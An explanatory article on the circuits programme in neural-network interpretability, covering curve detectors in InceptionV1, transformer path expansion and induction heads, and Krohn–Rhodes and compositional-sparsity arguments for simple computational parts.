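# Atoms of computation and the circuits programme for understanding neural networks

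## What is the circuits programme, and what would count as an atom of computation?

The circuits programme is a line of research into artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots. It aims to explain a trained network by finding meaningful parts inside it, then using the numbers set during training to work out how those parts connect. Six researchers at OpenAI set out the programme in the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour.

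The circuits programme depends on being able to divide a network into parts in a way that isn't arbitrary, and a network's computation might be too tangled for that. "Atom of computation" is a convenient label for the kind of part the programme needs, which is a primitive piece of a network that the network itself uses, that has a short algebraic description, and that combines with other pieces to produce behaviour.

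### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Between the two lie layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In much of the early circuits work that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias $b$, the neuron's output is

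$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

This output is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form a vector, which is the next layer's input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change from input to input.

The nonlinear step matters. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without ReLU a hundred layers would collapse into one. With it, even a tiny network can do something that no weighted sum can. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on (the logical operation XOR). Two neurons are enough:

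$$s = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad t = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{output} = s - 2t.$$

The neuron $s$ counts the inputs that are on. The neuron $t$ stays at zero unless both are on, so it computes AND. With one input on, the output is 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it is 2 − 2 = 0. A patient person could work all this out from the six weights and the one bias alone.

In real networks nobody picks the weights. They start out random, and a loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Training repeats this many times. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn,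 but not what they learn", so engineers discover the result only after training.

The two kinds of network that matter most in this research are convolutional networks and transformers. The programme began with InceptionV1, an image classifier. It is a convolutional network, meaning that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which Distill, the online journal that published the early circuits work, called a large number but one that a group effort could tackle. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately by taking a weighted sum, applying a nonlinearity and taking a second weighted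 sum. Both kinds of component add their results to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues began by claiming that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They used "feature" to mean a single number that depends on the input. A meaningful feature tracks a property that a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the layer's activations are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the direction $v$ gives the number $v_1a_1 + \dots + v_na_n$. The simplest case is a single neuron, where one entry of $v$ is one and the rest are zero, and most of the essay's examples are single neurons. Olah and colleagues allowed for other directions because some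 neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

The essay's second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that consists of a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weighted connections between them. The connection between two neurons in adjacent layers is a single weight. The connection between a direction $u$ in one layer and a direction $v$ in the next is $v^\top W u$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights joining the layers. The essay's best-known example is a family of curve detectors, whose weights researchers could read as a procedure for finding curves.

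The last claim, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. "Zoom In" called its evidence for this anecdotal and argued that the programme could survive without it. But the kind of research that made sense would depend on whether universality was true. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features that applied to any model. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year".

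Olah and colleagues described the three claims as "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but Olah and colleagues write that the third "turned out to be horribly wrong". They drew the comparison to defend stating a strong claim that might be false. It also shows that some claims in such a set can hold up when another fails, since Schwann was right about what organisms consist of but wrong about how cells form.

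The essay's claims were ambiguous from the start, because it offered them both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how it is useful to think about them. A direction may be a useful unit for the researcher without being a unit of the network's computation, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

The essay also proposed a standard of evidence. In 2020, interpretability researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Olah and colleagues compared this to the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of sciences that still lack a paradigm. Some researchers wanted to score interpretability methods with benchmarks, and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making small claims that an experiment could refute. Claims about a whole network's behaviour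 are hard to formulate and rarely quite true. Claims about a circuit of a few neurons are easier to test, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this rigour narrows the scope of the claims. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. The whole programme relies on this being possible, but they did not demonstrate it.

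*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, still described its approach as two steps, first identifying features and then describing the circuits through which they interact. But the word "circuit" is now used more loosely. Barez and colleagues define it so that the nodes can be features or whole components, such as an attention module, and the edges can be any flow of information. Such a circuit can show which components matter for a behaviour without explaining any individual weight.

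### Weights as a compiled program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, Olah compared a trained network with a compiled computer program to explain why understanding a network requires breaking it into parts. Compiling turns a programmer's code into binary instructions and generally strips out the variable names. A reverse engineer has to work out what the program does from the binary alone. The network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

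Even a small vision model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Programs have the same problem, but programmers get round it by reading the code, whose length does not explode with the number of inputs. A network's weights are a finite description too, but each weight describes only how one activation affects another. To understand a weight, one must first understand both activations, just as one must know what `x` and `y` stand for to understand the instruction `y = x + 5`.

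A layer's activations form a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and the space of such vectors is again too large to survey. The space of possible states of a computer's memory is just as large, but people can understand memory because it divides into variables that they can study one at a time. Olah concluded that activations must likewise split into independently understandable pieces. Independence matters because a hundred pieces with ten possible states each make a thousand cases if a researcher can study each piece separately, but $10^{100}$ if the meaning of each depends on the state of all the others.

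Olah allowed an exception for some networks, such as attention-only transformers, whose operations researchers can describe directly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. He also thought division into variables with coherent meanings mattered more than modularity, the grouping of a system into larger blocks. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but he found it "terrifying" to imagine a program whose memory did not divide into such variables.

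The comparison with software shows what the circuits programme needs, but it is weaker as evidence that networks provide it. Programs have variables because people wrote them with variables in mind, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network only to lower its loss. Olah suggested that because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, it may encourage features to line up with neurons, much as processors that operate on bytes encourage programmers to store one thing per byte. But he also noted that many neurons cannot be understood this way.

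### Four tests for an atom

Every network trivially divides into simple parts: additions, multiplications and ReLUs. A complete list of these operations would describe the network perfectly, but it would be about as enlightening as a record of every transistor that switches while a spreadsheet runs. The question is whether a level of parts exists above the arithmetic. In the XOR network it does, since "count the inputs that are on and subtract twice their AND" replaces the six weights, the bias and the two ReLUs. The saving is negligible in a network that small, but in one with billions of weights a similar saving would determine whether anyone could understand it.

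An atom at this higher level should first be impossible to split further in any useful way. Olah contrasts a car detector with a detector for cars and cats. Both are functions of the input, but the second looks like an arbitrary mixture of two things, and a definition of "feature" that includes it would also include every other mixture. The word "useful" is necessary because any vector can be split into the sum of two others.

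An atom should also have a short algebraic description, such as $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ for the AND neuron. The formula has to be much shorter than the arithmetic it replaces, because a table of the part's value for every possible input always exists and explains nothing. An English name such as "dog detector" is not enough either, because it doesn't give the function that the unit computes.

The network must also use the part. Information can be present in a layer's activations without affecting anything that comes later, and a flexible enough statistical method may find patterns that come from the method rather than the network. Researchers test for use by removing a part's activation (ablation) or replacing it with the activation from another input (patching), then looking at what changes in the output. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a feature, which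 must both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on it.

Finally, atoms should combine in a regular way, so that someone who knows what each one does alone and how strongly they connect can work out what they do together. In the XOR network, the rule for combining them is a weighted sum. If every pair of parts instead interacted in its own way, a description of a thousand parts would also need nearly half a million rules for their interactions.

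Additions and multiplications would pass all four tests, so the tests are worth applying only to parts that each replace many such operations. These parts tend to pass some tests and fail others. The network certainly uses its neurons, but a single neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated features. A direction that a second model has extracted from the activations may have a clear meaning but play no role in the network's computation.

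### No agreed definition

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of such a part, or even of a feature. Olah considered several definitions of a feature. It could be an articulable property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, but this rules out features that humans do not understand. It could be one of the independent units that a representation breaks down into, a definition he preferred but admitted was fuzzy. Or it could be anything a network would represent with a dedicated neuron if it had enough neurons, but this definition relies on a hypothetical network.

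The word "atom" has earlier uses. In neuroscience, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked in *The atoms of neural computation* whether the search for one circuit repeated throughout the cerebral cortex was misguided. In a companion FAQ, they suggested that the cortex may instead contain a varied set of elementary, reusable computations. In signal processing, an atom is one element of a dictionary, which is a collection of standard vectors, a few of which can be added together to form a given signal.

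Several recent definitions for language models build on the signal-processing sense. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suppose that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a large dictionary. They prove that if such a dictionary exists, is mathematically well behaved, and meets inputs varied enough to use every combination of $K$ directions, then no comparable dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ directions, and any smaller one must use at least $2K$ on some inputs. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins a single word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word to cancel the pavement. The theorem shows that if activations do have this structure, the choice of units is not arbitrary.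 As they say, it does not prove that networks have atoms.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, complain that the fundamental units of these models "remain undefined". They require that a few atoms at a time be enough to reconstruct the model's activations, and that the atoms lie nearly at right angles to one another. They measure these angles in an adjusted geometry, because changing a model's coordinates can change the angles between its vectors without changing its outputs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, look for a unique and complete list of atomic features, and doubt that sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular method, can find one.

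Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start with a fixed set of concepts that somebody wants to explain and require units that match them. Each unit should match only one concept and each concept only one unit, with no concept left out and no unit unused. Only a few units should be active on any input, because a person could not use an explanation with a thousand terms even if every term made sense. On this account, a unit is atomic relative to a chosen level of explanation, whereas for Peng and colleagues the activations alone determine the atoms.

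Despite that deep disagreement, all of these proposals define units of what activations represent, and none requires a formula for what a unit computes. Zhang and Wang note that their own conditions do not guarantee that later layers use a unit. A dictionary could therefore meet any of these definitions and still contain no atoms of computation.

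## What does a circuit look like when it is read from the weights?

Researchers have come closest to writing down what a trained network's parts compute in two cases. One is a family of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. The other is a pair of attention heads in small language models that together continue a repeated sequence.

### How InceptionV1 finds a curve

The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the previous layer.

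Because the network is convolutional, an early detector connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. Let $a_\phi(q)$ be the activation at position $q$ of the early curve detector with orientation $\phi$. Leaving other inputs aside, the later detector with orientation $\theta$ computes, at position $p$,

$$c_\theta(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{\phi}\sum_{d} W_{\theta\phi}(d)\, a_\phi(p+d)\Big),$$

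where $d$ runs over the 25 positions in the grid.

Olah and colleagues plotted these grids. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects. The later neuron therefore fires when short pieces of curve, all bending the right way, lie at each point along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the neuron. If the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector's curve fits it better.

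The grids also rotate. Turning both detectors through an angle $\alpha$ turns the pattern of weights through the same angle, as nearly as a grid of 25 squares allows:

$$W_{\theta+\alpha,\,\phi+\alpha}(R_\alpha d) \approx W_{\theta\phi}(d),$$

where $R_\alpha$ is the rotation. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. It means that anyone who understands how one curve detector works understands all ten.

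The plots simplify the network by leaving out a ReLU. The signal passes through two sets of weights with the ReLU between them, and each grid shows the product of the two sets alone. There is also a long tail of smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not know.

### The evidence that these neurons detect curves

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for their interpretation. The first four are based only on what excites the neurons, much like the evidence a neuroscientist would use, and the other three depend on the circuit.

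1. Adjusting an image until it excites the neuron as much as possible reliably produces a picture of a curve.
2. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Artificial drawings of curves excite the neuron only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. When a photograph that excites one detector rotates, that detector gradually stops firing and the next in the family starts.
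5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a procedure for finding curves.
6. Later neurons that take input from the detectors respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals, and use the detectors in the expected way.
7. Neurons whose weights a person has set by hand, following the same procedure, behave much like the originals.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to spend a week examining the neurons' behaviour for *Curve Detectors*, but it took months. Much of the work concerned a single neuron, which fires in about 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. His labels matched the activations well, and the strongest activations came from clear curves. But the neuron usually fires weakly when it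 fires at all, and many of the images that excited it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

"Curve Detectors" attributes the remaining disagreements between the neuron and the labeller to labelling errors and noise. Pictures of how much each input had contributed to the neuron's activation revealed faint curves in many of the disputed images. This explanation is reasonable, but it tends to treat any disagreement as the labeller's mistake. Drawn curves give a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows their exact orientation and radius. Some drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what the neuron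 mostly does, but it does not predict the neuron's exact output.

The ten neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to two orientations at once, help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. This method revealed additional curve detectors that are not apparent from single neurons and that fill some of the gaps. The list of neurons was therefore missing some features, even in the programme's best-known example.

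### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The seventh and most demanding argument uses a small Python program that Olah described in a set of slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). The program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Simple edge filters feed detectors for fragments of line. These feed detectors for whole lines and early curves, which feed the full curve detectors. At each step the positive weights follow the outline of the shape, and each family of neurons consists of rotated copies of one pattern.

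In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-written detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves. The hand-written detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but did not reproduce their tolerance for changes in colour and texture. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in his list of open problems *200 COP in MI*, says the circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters and reports that inserting the hand-written neurons mostly recovered the original performance.

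Nobody could have built a working replacement from an explanation of the weights that was merely plausible. But the theory covers drawn curves better than any other input. The match on them shows that the procedure is enough to detect curves, but not what else the network's own weights do, including the many small ones that nobody has explained.

### Dog heads and recurring patterns

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred dog breeds, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for dog heads across four layers. The network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, with matching neurons at each stage, and the pathways inhibit each other. At the end, both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

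An idealised version shows what the inhibition does. If $L$ and $R$ are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, each 0 or 1, and each fully cancels the other, the circuit computes

$$\max(0,\; L - R) + \max(0,\; R - L).$$

This is another way of computing XOR. In the real network the inhibition is only partial, and Olah and colleagues say the circuit has "some XOR like properties".

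The weights depend on position, although something much cruder could have worked, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Neurons for a head joined to a neck, for instance, respond only when the head is on the correct side. Olah removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks to test whether the network uses this pathway, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. Some parts of heads also influence the final neurons more directly than through the two pathways.

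Olah and colleagues found patterns like these repeatedly and called them circuit motifs, a term from systems biology. One motif is equivariance, which also appears in neurons that detect fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. These neurons probably help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Unioning over cases is a second motif, and superposition is a third. They saw superposition where a car detector's signal spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Motifs save work because a researcher who understands one can recognise it in other circuits. Olah and colleagues suggested that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

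### A transformer as a sum of paths

A language model has no equivalent of the curve pictures that help people interpret a vision model. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) instead gave the weights a meaning by multiplying the weight matrices together until the rows and columns of each product both corresponded to words.

They needed this because the individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream need not mean anything. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues also simplified the problem by studying models with attention heads but no MLP layers, and by leaving out of the equations both biases and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

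A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of around 50,000. The vector $t_i$ represents the token at position $i$, with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into the starting vector of the residual stream, $x_i = W_E t_i$. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In a model with no layers in between, the logits are $W_U W_E t_i$, so the model can only learn which token tends to follow which.

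An attention head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ at each position $j$, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$. With $A_{ij}$ as the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ only ever act together, so their product can be written as a single matrix, $W_{OV}$.

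In a model with one layer of heads, adding the output of every head $h$ to the starting vector, multiplying by $W_U$ and substituting $x_j = W_E t_j$ gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

In the path expansion, the term $W_U W_E$ is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and it captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Every other term is a path through one head.

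The attention pattern has its own matrix. A head computes a query vector $W_Q x_i$ at the position doing the attending and a key vector $W_K x_j$ at each position it might attend to, and their dot product is the score for that pair. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$,

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(t_i^\top\, W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\; t_j\big),$$

where softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and $j$ covers only the current position and earlier ones.

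Each head thus reduces to two enormous tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, gives the score for attending from one token to another. The OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. A large entry in the QK table and a large entry in the OV table can together form a rule about three tokens. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the model raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset".

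The tables also explain some errors. A single head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV table links it to "mind" and "bay", and neither table contains all three words. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently.

Many of the heads mainly copy, which means that attending to a token raises that token's score. The eigenvalues of the OV table provide an automatic test for copying. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model the positive ones dominated. The test is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens.

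Elhage and colleagues compared their grasp of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They wrote that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery". The formula for a head is short, but it refers to an OV table with about 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can hold in mind.

### Induction heads

With two layers of heads, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written. The most interesting result is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the score of B.

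Take the sequence A B C A. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before and writes a mark recording which token it found there. At the final A, the induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches the mark "after A". That mark sits on B, so the head attends to B and copies it into the prediction. Suppose that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

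| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | after A | after B | after C |
| Score for attention from position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax gives position 2 $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 98%, of the attention, so nearly everything the head copies comes from B. The procedure is the same whatever A and B are.

In the weights, the mark at position $j$ is $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1}$. The part of the induction head's score that comes from this mark is therefore

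$$t_i^\top\; W_E^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E\; t_{j-1}.$$

The product of the four matrices should give a high score when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. Heads can also combine through their queries or values, but in the model they analysed, they found significant composition only through keys, and only with one first-layer head. A software bug caused an error in their original diagram of these measurements, and they later added a corrected one.

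The researchers also tested the mechanism on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of which words usually go together was useless there, but the induction heads still attended to the token that would come next. If the account is right, the matching matrix and the OV table should also both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and for every induction head they did. This check was not circular, because the researchers had picked the heads for strong composition, which could just as well have been negative.

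### From small models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues read induction heads from the weights of very small models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether these heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a passage with how well it predicts the 50th.

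Reading the weights of large models was too difficult, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that attends to the right place in a repeated random sequence and raises the score of the right token. Its experiments followed 34 transformers through training and included more than 50,000 head ablations. In models with more than one layer, most in-context learning appeared abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. An architectural change that shifted when induction heads formed also shifted when in-context learning appeared.

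They graded their own evidence by the type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In small models, the causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning came from ablation, supported in attention-only models by analysis of the weights. In large models, the argument rests mainly on the fact that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, and something else that forms during that period could be responsible. Literal copying also can't explain all in-context learning in large models, because it includes tasks such as translation, for which a head would have to match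 words that are only similar in meaning. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do both, but could not yet prove that the mechanism was the same.

Later researchers have treated the circuit itself as well established. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how it forms. They called the evidence for induction heads robust, but said only that the heads "may be critical" for in-context learning, and added that relatively little was known about why a model has several of them. By November 2026 induction heads had become a standard example, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in their chapters on extracting features, on circuits and on how models learn.

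### Why these circuits were readable

Symmetry made the curve circuit much easier to understand. The same pattern recurs at every orientation, which reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about fifty. The detectors are also only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers could follow every connection back to the image, and curves with chosen properties are easy to draw. These advantages fade deeper in the network. According to Olah's 2020 slides, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers.

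The attention-only models are readable because they are nearly linear. Apart from the softmax that sets the attention pattern, they use only addition and matrix multiplication, so a researcher can expand the whole model into separate paths. The expansion becomes harder to read with depth, because the number of two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head chains with the cube. In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could ignore chains in which one head passes its information on through another, because removing them made little difference to the loss. They expected such chains to matter more in larger models.

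MLP layers are a bigger obstacle because they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and their nonlinearity blocks the expansion. Many attention heads also interact with them, so this method can explain less than the remaining third of the model. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way forward was to find MLP neurons that each make sense alone, but they had had little success finding any.

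## Is there reason to expect simple parts at all?

Researchers studied curve detectors and induction heads partly because those parts looked easy to understand, so they are weak evidence about the rest of a network. A more general case for simple parts has to come from theory. The oldest such argument concerns a class of machines that provably have atoms.

### Machines that provably have atoms

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads symbols one at a time. Its next state $q_t$ depends only on its current state and the symbol $\sigma_t$ it has just read:

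$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

A light switch is an automaton with two states. A Rubik's Cube is an automaton with an enormous number of states, and its input symbols are turns of the six faces.

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that two kinds of part are enough to simulate any finite automaton. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020) gives a short introduction to the result. One kind of part is the flip-flop, a one-bit memory whose inputs write 0, write 1 or leave the bit alone. The other kind never loses information, because its inputs only rearrange its states and later inputs can undo the change. These rearrangements form a mathematical group, and the theorem needs only simple groups, which, like prime numbers, do not factor into smaller ones. The parts form a feed-forward cascade, in which each part receives only the outside input and the states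 of the parts before it.

A counter modulo 4, which goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, shows how a cascade works. Its group is not simple, but two counters modulo 2 can do the same job. Call their states $a$ and $b$. At each tick the first counter flips, and the second flips only if the first held 1 before the tick:

$$b \leftarrow b \oplus a, \qquad a \leftarrow a \oplus 1,$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2 and both updates use the old value of $a$.

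| Ticks | $b$ | $a$ | Count, $2b + a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two unconnected counters would both return to 0 after two ticks, so the connection between them matters as much as the parts.

These parts are primitive and combine according to a fixed rule, but the decomposition is not unique. A modulo-6 counter can consist of a modulo-2 counter that advances a modulo-3 counter each time it wraps round, a modulo-3 counter that advances a modulo-2 counter in the same way, or the two running side by side. All three designs use the same two groups, but the state of the modulo-3 counter means something different in each.

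The theorem also covers only how a machine's state changes. A language model that reads a fixed number of tokens is technically a finite automaton whose state is the text in its window, and flip-flops that store the text are enough to reproduce that state. People mainly want to understand how the model gets from the stored text to a prediction, and the theorem does not decompose that step.

### Shortcuts through an automaton

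The theorem has still helped researchers study what transformers can compute. An automaton takes $T$ steps to read $T$ symbols, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than $T$. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) shows how a transformer with so few layers can produce every state correctly.

One method works for all automata. Each symbol defines a function from the current state to the next, and a network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for eight symbols and about $\log_2 T$ rounds for $T$ symbols.

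Another method uses the Krohn–Rhodes parts. To count modulo 2, an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions, which in effect adds up the ticks, and an MLP takes the remainder. A head imitates a flip-flop by attending to the most recent position that wrote to the memory. MLPs and the residual stream connect the parts into a cascade. In the modulo-4 counter, for example, early layers can work out $a$ at every position at once, and later layers can count the ticks that arrived while $a$ was 1. The method works when the automaton is solvable, meaning that its decomposition needs only groups in which the order of operations makes no difference.

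With $|Q|$ as the number of states, the depths are:

| Automaton | Depth needed for $T$ symbols |
|---|---|
| Any | $O(\log T)$ |
| Any solvable one | $O(\lvert Q\rvert^2 \log \lvert Q\rvert)$, however long the input |
| A walker on a line of cells with a wall at each end | 2, however long the line or the input |

Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of constant depth and reasonable width and precision can simulate a non-solvable automaton unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but the question was still open in August 2026. The smallest non-solvable automaton has only five states.

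There can also be very many parts. In the construction for solvable automata, the width of the MLPs includes the term $|Q|^{O(2^{|Q|})}$. With ten states, and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, that is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. This is an upper limit for one construction, and a network might need much less width. The walker in the table is an extreme case for the standard decomposition, yet attention can simulate it in two layers by detecting the nearest wall. The most efficient parts for a network therefore depend on its architecture as well as the task, and they need not be the parts in the algebraic decomposition.

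Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on many automata. The networks learned shortcuts that were almost perfect on sequences like those in training, and a preliminary look inside them supported the theoretical constructions. But the shortcuts were brittle on other data, including sequences of unfamiliar lengths. A network built from exact counters and flip-flops should not have this problem, so the trained networks probably contained approximations that worked only over the range covered in training.

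### Small parts are guaranteed, meaningful ones are not

Most tasks that interest people are not given as small automata. Tomaso Poggio and others have spent about a decade developing a second argument, which covers nearly everything a computer can do in practice. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a function of $d$ inputs as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on at most $c$ variables, where $c$ is a small constant. The number of simpler functions must grow no faster than a polynomial in $d$.

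They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates. The circuit needs only polynomially many gates, each with only a few inputs, so the gates are the required parts.

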